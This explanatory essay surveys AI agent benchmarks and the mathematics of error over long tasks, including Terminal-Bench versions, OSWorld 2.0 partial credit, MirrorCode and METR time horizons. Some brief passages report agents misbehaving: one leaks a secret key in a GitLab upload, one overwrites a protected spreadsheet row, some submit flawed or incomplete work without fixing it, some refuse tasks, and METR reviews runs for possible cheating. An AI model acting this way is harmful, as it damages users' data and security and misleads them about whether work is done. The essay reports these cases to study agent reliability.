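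Version 2.1 repaired almost a third of the tasks, so small differences between scores on version 2.0 may partly reflect faults in the benchmark. Version 3.0 was meant to separate models whose scores had bunched together near the top. Six models that had scored between 74.6% and 83.8% on version 2.1 scored between 14.3% and 33.8% on version 3.0. The gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points.

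Since then, Terminal-Bench's version number has indicated whether old results remain valid. A change in the first digit means that the tasks, instructions or computing resources have changed, so testers must rerun the agents. A change in the second digit means that only the tests have changed, so testers only need to regrade the saved outputs. A change in the third digit covers matters such as documentation and leaves the old results valid.

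Version 4.0 therefore has a new first digit even though it contains no new tasks. The maintainers removed two tasks that the latest models solved in all five attempts, two that models refused to do, two with solutions online, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also corrected 19 others. Scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't directly comparable, even for the same model. Opus 5.5 led the version 4.0 leaderboard in autumn 2026 with 64.8%.

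### Two ways to reach 34%

Each of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 is worth 1.35 points, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol (34.4%) and Fable 5 (33.8%) is less than half a task. But according to Terminal-Bench, Sol took more actions and used only about half as many tokens. Fable 5 therefore used more than twice as many tokens per action on average.

Fable 5 may think for longer before each command, while Sol tries something, looks at the result and tries again. Or Fable 5 may put more work into each action, for example by writing a long script where Sol would enter several short commands. Their different harnesses could also be responsible.

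Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra differ in the same way and were also nearly tied, at 21.1% and 20.8%. Neither way of working has an obvious advantage on this benchmark. The difference would matter to someone who had to approve every action, because Sol would interrupt them more often.

### Tasks in a web browser

In a browser, the agent clicks, types and scrolls instead of entering commands. WebArena, an older but still widely used benchmark, has 812 tasks on private copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. Private copies matter because real websites change. WebWalkerQA uses live pages, and some of its evidence had disappeared by the time *Web$hell* (2026) used it, so *Web$hell* could evaluate only the 420 questions that still had usable pages.

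WebArena's verifier grades a task that changes something, such as adding an item to a basket, by inspecting the final state of the website or its database. It grades a request for information by comparing the agent's answer with a reference. The first method resembles Terminal-Bench's, and the second resembles that of a reasoning benchmark, except that the agent must find the material itself. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a repaired version with audited tasks and reference answers. Its verifier always gives the same result for the same evidence, and it checks the recorded interactions as well as the outcome.

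People complete about 78% of WebArena's original tasks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It puts the best agents at 35–45%, but that figure is probably too old to describe models from 2026. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) calls the WebArena tasks long-horizon, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of desktop work, describes them as mostly short and narrow.

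Newer browser benchmarks use longer tasks that cross several websites, which makes them harder to grade. *CAP* (2026), which has 420 such tasks, warns that a verifier with access only to the final output may accept claims that don't match the websites. But *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) notes that the developers of Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks drawn from real browsing histories, consider it inadequate to have a language model judge an entire long run at once.

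### Desktop work and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's instructions, collecting receipts from email, matching them with bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the task while the agent is working, and the agent has to ask the user, simulated by a language model, about one inconsistency.

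OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and tests the final state against all of them. This distinguishes an agent that forgot one attachment from one that never opened the form, whereas a pass-or-fail grade would treat them the same. The agent can complete the checkpoints in any order. Programs do most of the grading, and language models judging from checklists account for 11.5% of the total score. During development, two people completed each task to check that it was possible and that the checkpoints captured the intended result.

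The benchmark reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the score on task i as sᵢ, from 0 to 1, and the number of tasks as N:

- Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.
- Full completion, also called the binary score, = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

Full completion and partial scores can rank models differently. If B is the full-completion rate and P is the partial score, both in percent, the average credit on unfinished tasks is (P − B) / (100 − B). The last column of the table gives this average.

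| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

In the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score but five points behind on full completion, because it finishes fewer tasks but gets further on the ones it fails. Someone who plans to complete the work by hand might prefer GPT-5.5. Full completion is more relevant for unattended operation. For example, an expense claim that earns half the credit doesn't necessarily recover half the money, and submitting the wrong amount could be worse than submitting nothing.

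Scores have risen quickly since June. In autumn 2026, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard listed Opus 5 at 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial completion. A second Opus 5 entry, with the same effort setting and tools, had 31.4% full completion. The labels evidently omit some condition that affects the score.

Anyone quoting an OSWorld 2.0 result also needs to say which type of score it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a collection of published results, identifies this as a partial score on the offline subset of tasks, with simulated response times. The most comparable figure for Opus 5 is therefore 77.7% rather than 44.3%, though the comparison is still loose because the conditions differ.

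Neither score fully covers side effects, which *OSWorld 2.0* examines separately on a subset of tasks. In one example, an agent successfully uploads a code project to GitLab as requested, but the upload includes a secret access key that someone had left in one of the files. Strangers could use the leaked key to access the owner's account.

### Customers and company policy

τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve a customer while following a company's written policy. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent can read and change a database of orders or bookings, and a language model plays the customer from private instructions. The agent doesn't see those instructions and has to ask what the customer wants. These tasks are long in turns of conversation and tool calls, not in hours of human work.

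Exact grading requires a single correct result, so Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's wishes so that only one outcome is possible under the policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run passes if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information. A program checks the messages by searching for expected pieces of text.

In telephone support, the customer may also have to act, for example by restarting a device or changing a setting. *τ²-Bench* (2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well, so the agent must keep track of changes it didn't make. *MUA-RL* (2025), which describes training agents for such conversations, notes that the telecom tasks let both sides act, as in real technical support.

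A simulated customer is cheap and always available, but it adds a second language model whose behaviour affects the grade. *Lost in Simulation* argues that such customers are unreliable substitutes for people. The test becomes easier than the real job if a simulated customer volunteers an order number that the agent would have to ask a real customer for. A simulated customer that misreads its instructions can also make a competent agent fail.

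GPT-4o's τ-bench scores date from 2024, so they provide little evidence about current agents. In a newer, related benchmark, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), agents build a customer-service agent from a company's documents and conversations with a simulated client. Its 53 tasks are longer, but every policy fact is available somewhere and the documents don't contradict each other. The researchers acknowledge that real projects have missing and contradictory requirements, and that noticing them is part of the job. Each system also builds only one agent per task, so the scores don't show how much results vary between attempts.

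### Rebuilding a program over several days

In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without access to the source code or the internet. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and study example tests. It has to work out a structure for the whole program and reproduce the original's behaviour exactly.

Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by memorising the expected outputs. After the run, the harness moves the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program, so the code can't simply call it. The agent's program must match the original's output on every test. A program that does this passes even if its code is too tangled for anyone to maintain.

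The tasks vary greatly in size. In one run described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but this is a wide estimate, not a measured baseline, so the comparison is uncertain. One of the largest tasks took an agent 19 days and cost $2,600.

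The best gotree versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case in a little-used command for editing dates. Epoch AI counts this as nearly perfect, but its rule requires passing 100% of the tests, so the task remains unsolved. A software team could probably use the program after fixing that fault. A strict pass rate can therefore understate how much useful work an agent has done, though a partial score can make unfinished work look more complete than it is.

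In July 2026, the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports a higher figure from the MirrorCode paper, where 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run, a measure closer to pass@k than to pass@1. The current leaderboard also uses only the 15 larger programs and gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the paper.

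Most of the original programs are public, and the models have probably seen some of their code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they showed signs of having memorised. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, although it may still help. The tasks are also unusually well specified, because an agent that is unsure what a command should do can run the original program. A team building something new has no finished version to consult.

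### The abilities behind one score

Agents fail long tasks for different reasons, which the final score often doesn't distinguish. Epoch AI notes that Terminal-Bench requires a model to plan its own steps, know how to use the available programs and understand the current state of the machine. The Raman agent chose and ran a sensible method but didn't check the result. The kernel agent chose an unsuitable tool and didn't recover.

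Two strong models failed a purchase-order task in OSWorld 2.0 in different ways. During the task, messages arrive that change the budget, the suppliers and the approval rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval for one purchase. Both score zero on full completion, even though GPT-5.5 needed a safer way to edit the file and Opus 4.7 needed to keep better track of the messages.

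*OSWorld 2.0* classified short stretches of each agent's run by activity and found that recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% for every model. The agents failed most of their tasks, so the low share is unlikely to mean that they made few mistakes. Some noticed a problem and submitted the work without fixing it.

The score also makes it hard to tell whether an agent stopped when it should have. When a visa-document task lacked the required financial evidence, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing papers. Under full-completion scoring, an agent that stopped and reported the gap would also have got zero if it didn't finish the task. But its report would be far more useful to the applicant, because it would leave time to find the papers.

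## How small error rates add up over many steps

An agent can fail a long task because of a single mistake, as GPT-5.5 did when it overwrote a protected row in the purchase-order spreadsheet. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make such a mistake, and a short formula shows how quickly the risk grows.

Suppose a task has H steps, every step has to be right, and the agent gets each one right with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of completing the task is then

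success = p^H

This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of runs. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

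Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with a 50% success rate. At accuracies this high, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially. However, the last column shows that an agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right can complete tasks of only ten steps if it must succeed 99% of the time.

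### When the better reasoner falls behind

The formula also shows how two models can swap ranks. Suppose repairing the server takes one hard step (working out why it failed) and a number of routine ones (such as listing folders and editing settings). Model A gets the hard step right 90% of the time and each routine step right 99% of the time. Model B gets the hard step right 70% of the time and each routine step right 99.8% of the time.

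| Routine steps | Model A | Model B | Model A, repairing 80% of its slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 81% | 69% | 88% |
| 31 | 66% | 66% | 85% |
| 100 | 33% | 57% | 74% |

A reasoning benchmark that posed the diagnosis as a question would put A 20 points ahead. A still leads after 10 routine steps, but B catches up at about 31 and leads by 24 points at 100. Both rankings are correct, and they differ because the hard step causes most failures in a short task, while the routine steps cause most failures in a long one.

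In the last column, A notices and repairs 80% of its routine slips before they do any damage. This cuts its effective error rate from 1% to 0.2% per step, the same as B's, so its advantage on the hard step keeps it ahead at every length. Repairing 55% of its slips would be enough to match B at 100 steps. Noticing errors therefore helps an agent on long tasks, but a single-step test that only counts correct answers would not measure it. The calculation favors A, though, because it ignores the extra steps that repairs take and the risk that an agent checking its work will "correct" something that was already right.

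### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

A real agent's accuracy may change from step to step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

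They first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same at every step, it would have to be about 95% to produce that result, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first step. The models performed almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the running total while doing both.

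Step accuracy fell as the runs went on. The longer conversation history might have made the task harder, or the model's earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors increased. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained mistakes.

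The researchers call this self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so a conversation full of wrong totals may make another wrong total more likely. If so, p falls after the first error, and the formula overestimates the success rate on any task where an agent could still recover from an error.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't show this effect. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may make models less likely to continue the pattern. Another possibility is that the models treat each turn separately, since the harness removes their earlier reasoning and they don't refer back to their earlier answers.

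This result doesn't show that thinking models repair their mistakes, because the test counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. A model could score 100% on every turn after its first mistake and still finish with the wrong answer. Asking models to recheck the total before each turn helped little. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used so much text that they ran out of room. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

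The researchers also measured how many additions a thinking model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-accuracy formula, these lengths correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% for GPT-5, 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's limit was about five times Claude 4 Sonnet's, although their step accuracies differed by only 0.04 percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to newer models.

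How the work is divided can also matter. For the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse when they were split into many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did best when the turns were either very small or very large. A harness that breaks work into small steps could therefore favour one model over another.

Administering a server differs from adding numbers because it involves many possible actions and often several correct plans. To check more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agentic benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated or built on an earlier mistake. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct was subjective, so the percentages show only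 that the pattern is common.

### More steps or more text

Long runs also produce long records, so it is hard to tell whether agents fail because of the number of steps or the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to separate the two using simple synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances. Nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, received 2 to 32 operations in one of three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single prompt.

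Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one. Shortening the history didn't slow the decline, as it should have if the amount of text were the main problem. When all the operations came in a single prompt, the odds fell by about 33% per doubling, statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline.

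The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Shortening the history can remove intermediate work that the model needs. In Sinha and colleagues' test, showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy, probably because the last total was all it needed to continue. Together, the two results suggest that a harness can safely drop old text only if the remaining steps don't depend on it. There is also reason to be cautious about the rest of Mittal's paper, which projects 42% success over eight steps from a mean step accuracy of 61%, even though 0.61^8 is about 2%.

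### Ten models on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested the decline on work closer to what people give agents. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 for each combination of subject and length. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes, medium ones 5 to 30 minutes, long ones 30 minutes to two hours, and very long ones at least two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs.

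In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. These are some of the individual results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Short tasks | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% ± 4.0 | 66.7% ± 9.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% ± 4.5 | 82.8% ± 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% ± 4.5 | 79.8% ± 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% ± 5.1 | 79.8% ± 7.6 |
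| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% ± 8.6 | 34.3% ± 9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% ± 8.6 | 54.5% ± 9.1 |

The results are evidence that models which tie on short tasks can be far apart on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B differ by one point on short tasks and by 20 on very long ones. The results are weaker evidence of a reversal like the one in the example of models A and B. GLM-4.5 Air drops from first place to fourth, but the top four are within two points of each other on short tasks, well within the margin of error, and a second table in the paper gives GLM-4.5 Air 91%, the lowest of the four.

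How steeply success falls depends on the kind of work. Averaged over all ten models, the partial-credit score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones. For web research it fell from 0.80 to 0.63, and for document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that are long in human time often need only a few tool calls.

GLM-4.5 Air's decline comes mostly from web research. On long and very long tasks combined, it was within about a point of MiniMax M2.5 in the other two subjects, but it succeeded on 50.0% of the web tasks, compared with MiniMax M2.5's 79.3%. Llama 3.3 70B was instead weak in software engineering, where it succeeded on 12.1% of tasks, compared with 68.2% in web research. A different mix of subjects would therefore change how the models rank on long tasks, even if the tasks stayed the same length.

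Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than p^H predicts because errors lead to further errors. Their calculation treats a long task as four short ones. It predicts 33% success for Qwen3 30B, which achieved 22%, but 74% for DeepSeek V3, which achieved 85%. MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 also did slightly better than predicted, so the claim doesn't hold for the best models. The factor of four is a guess, because the longest tasks in the "long" group take people 24 times as long as the longest short ones.

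Some failures also came too early for accumulated errors to explain them. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The researchers see this as another sign that one error leads to more, but the first parts of long tasks may be harder. The harness could also have caused some of the decline, since it stopped runs that exceeded 120,000 tokens of input or repeated the same action three times within six steps, and runs on long tasks are more likely to reach either limit.

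The second harness gave agents a scratchpad for notes to help them keep track of long tasks. The scratchpad didn't improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores on the longer tasks, and Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing notes took extra steps, and the harness added all the notes to the prompt on every turn.

The paper also reports that the best models "melt down" more often on long tasks, with DeepSeek V3 doing so in 19% of its very long runs. Its detector measures how varied an agent's tool calls are, five calls at a time. At the chosen threshold, it can trigger only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. A competent agent could do that by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running a test. An agent stuck repeating one command would score low, so the detector would miss the most obvious kind of breakdown.

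### From steps to human time

Most real tasks don't come with a count of their steps, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, measures a task's length by how long humans take to complete it. The paper combines two existing sets of longer tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new short ones. METR now runs every task six times, checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget, and has people review runs in which the agent may have cheated.

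The curve that METR fits to the results has two adjustable numbers for each agent. One is the 50% horizon, T. The other is the slope β, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(T / t)

where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. When t equals T, the logarithm is zero and the odds are even. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling raised the odds of failure by about 80%. When applying the method to other benchmarks, METR left out those where β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because human time then says too little about which tasks an agent will fail.

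The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the same curve is 80%. When β is 0.6, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler explanation of the same data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The agent's chance of success then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

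success = 2^(−t / T)

If a task consists of many parts that must all succeed, and the agent cannot recover from a failure, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. This is the same p^H formula, with minutes in place of steps.

Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered that close enough given the noise in the data. His curve fitted the agents about as well as the original one, with one fewer parameter.

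### Why the 80% horizon can be so short

Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the prediction. On the original task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of about 9%. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. Its logistic curve had a slope of about 0.4, compared with an average of 0.6. A model with the average slope could match Opus 4.5's 80% horizon with a 50% horizon of only about 2 hours 15 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.5's.

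One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times, which adds a number k to the constant-hazard formula:

success = 2^(−(t / T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for people. Because of these results, Ord abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

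For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. If an agent with k = 0.6 and a group of people with k = 0.37 both had a 50% horizon of one hour, the agent would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks and the people on 31%. On six-minute tasks, the agent would succeed 84% of the time and the people 74%. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. Better error correction might explain this pattern, but so might differences in ability between the people, because the weaker ones fail early and success on longer tasks then depends on the stronger ones.

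A falling hazard need not contradict the finding that mistakes lead to more mistakes, because Hamilton's data record whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. His curve therefore compares tasks of different lengths instead of following a single run. Ord had already pointed out that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half the tasks have a step accuracy of 99.9% and the other half 98.1%, an average of 99%. Over 100 steps, the agent completes 90% of the first kind and 15% of the second, or 53% overall, whereas a step accuracy of 99% on every task would give 37%. The agent's hazard is constant within each task, but as tasks get longer, nearly all of its successes come from the easier kind, which makes the decline look slower. METR's tasks do seem to vary this much, since the GPT-5 agent always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon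 and never solved another third.

Failures unrelated to task length could produce the same gap, as the hard step does in the example of models A and B. Suppose an agent fails 16% of tasks of any length because it misunderstands the instructions, lacks one piece of knowledge or meets a faulty test. Even if its hazard is otherwise constant, its 80% horizon would be about 9% of its 50% horizon, the same as for Opus 4.5. A low ratio therefore need not mean that an agent is bad at sustained work, though this example doesn't show that Opus 4.5 failed for those reasons.

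Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this flat stretch. The logistic curve can't reproduce the stretch, so it may have misplaced the 80% point.

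The gap may be partly noise. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, which would have explained its weak 80% result, but Hamilton's updated fit gave it about the same k as other agents. This puzzled Ord, who noted that there is little data for any individual model.

### What the curves predict at 99%

The choice of curve matters most at the success rates people would want before leaving an agent alone. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, typical values give these predictions:

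| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 97 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 60 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 45 minutes | 16 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves differ by a factor of about six at a 99% success rate, though the factor depends on the exact values fitted, and Ord puts it at 20. The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the two on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. He estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

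METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent scores 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, as the 50% and 80% horizons have. That is plausible if new models mainly lower the hazard at all lengths, as Hamilton found. The 99% horizon would still be far below the 50% horizon, by an unknown amount.

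### What METR can measure now

The 50% horizon is also hard to measure for the best agents, because testers need tasks that an agent fails about half the time, and these agents now complete most of the tasks in the suite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

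The tasks had changed again by 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models for the research group in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which the group's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

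Such tasks are harder to fit into any of the formulas. A longer coding task mainly adds steps that a program can check, and an agent can run the tests to find its mistakes. But an agent designing an evaluation might carry out every step correctly and still produce something useless because it chose the wrong question at the start. Raising its step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% wouldn't correct that choice.

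## What changes when a model must find information and act on it

Most of the long tasks described so far are also interactive. An agent may fail one because it has many steps, or because the agent has to look things up and change things along the way. Separating these causes requires benchmarks with long tasks that aren't interactive, or short tasks that are.

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, with all the facts in the prompt. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) moves those facts into a searchable database. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) keeps everything in the prompt but requires long reasoning. Its benchmark, ProloNg, has models work through chains of deduction from statements in the logic language Prolog, up to 22 levels deep in 62,000 tokens of text. In *UltraHorizon*, agents must uncover hidden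 rules by interacting with an environment, and a run at the heaviest setting averages more than 400 tool calls.

| | Information given | Information to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Short | GSM8K | GSM-Agent |
| Long | ProloNg | UltraHorizon |

Length alone can make a model fail. All eight models tested on ProloNg fell to chance level as the deductions got deeper, even though they had all the information they needed and no command could fail. On UltraHorizon, agents scored far below people, but the length, the searching or both could explain the gap. Only the top row of the table uses the same problems in both columns, so it gives the clearest evidence of the effect of searching.

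### The same sums with the facts hidden

Zhu and colleagues split each GSM8K problem into a question and a set of facts, then had a language model write a document around each fact. A problem has 4.4 documents on average, and the database holds 32,315. The agent sees only the question, such as how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. Each search returns the five closest documents, and the agent can page through up to 100 results. For 30% of the documents, the researchers removed the person's name from the searchable text, so the agent can't find everything by searching for "Kelly".

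The benchmark includes only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve with the right documents in the prompt, so the arithmetic shouldn't be too hard for newer models. GPT-5's score still fell by about 33 percentage points when it had to find the documents itself, and DeepSeek-V3's fell by about 80. Both must have scored close to 100% with the documents supplied, so a test that supplied them would have ranked the two models about equally.

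| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per problem | Found every needed document | Calls that were revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56% | 7.4 | 42% | 16% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 9% | 4% |

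The scores come from 100 problems, so gaps of a few points mean little. The wide gaps correlate fairly closely with the number of tool calls. DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one call per problem, although a typical problem needs four documents.

Zhu and colleagues think revisiting is the more important behaviour. They sorted the documents into 250 groups by topic and counted a search as a revisit if it returned to a group that the agent had searched before and then left. In the Kelly and Becky task, o3 searched the financial records for a "ledger" without finding what it needed. Two searches later, it searched the same group again in plainer words and found Becky's discount record. Across the models, the share of searches that were revisits correlates strongly with accuracy.

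That correlation is hard to interpret, because an agent needs at least three searches to revisit anything, so models that stop early score low on both. The researchers tried to separate the quality of searches from their number by telling three open models to carry on whenever they tried to stop. Kimi K2 went from 5 calls to 25, and revisits rose from 12% of its calls to nearly a third, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%, so neither extra searching nor revisiting helped it much. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 20% to 13%. Llama 4 Scout's doubled from 13% to 26%, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that extra searching brings only marginal gains.

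The researchers also gave models a second search tool, with instructions to use it for returning to earlier queries. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 19% to 46%, or to 42% when the same tool came with instructions to try new queries. In both cases the model went from about one call per problem to about four, so most of the gain probably came from continuing to search after the first attempt. Stopping too early looks like the main fault in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K2 had a further problem, since forced searching increased the share of problems on which it found every document from 24% to 44% but raised its accuracy by only three points.

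The models' abilities don't explain the whole drop. Twelve of the 100 problems were not solved by any model, and some of those may have become ambiguous when the researchers split them up. Scores also depend on the search engine. With a database one-sixteenth the size, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% instead of 38%, without searching more. With a weaker method of matching queries to documents, it scored 23%, well behind Kimi K2, which it had narrowly beaten before.

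Zhu and colleagues left a Claude Opus model out of the comparison because it kept asking the user for the missing facts. There was no user to answer, and the model scored 4%. With a real user, asking could have been the quickest way to finish the task.

GSM-Agent tests finding information but not acting on it. A search leaves the database as it was, so a bad one costs only time.

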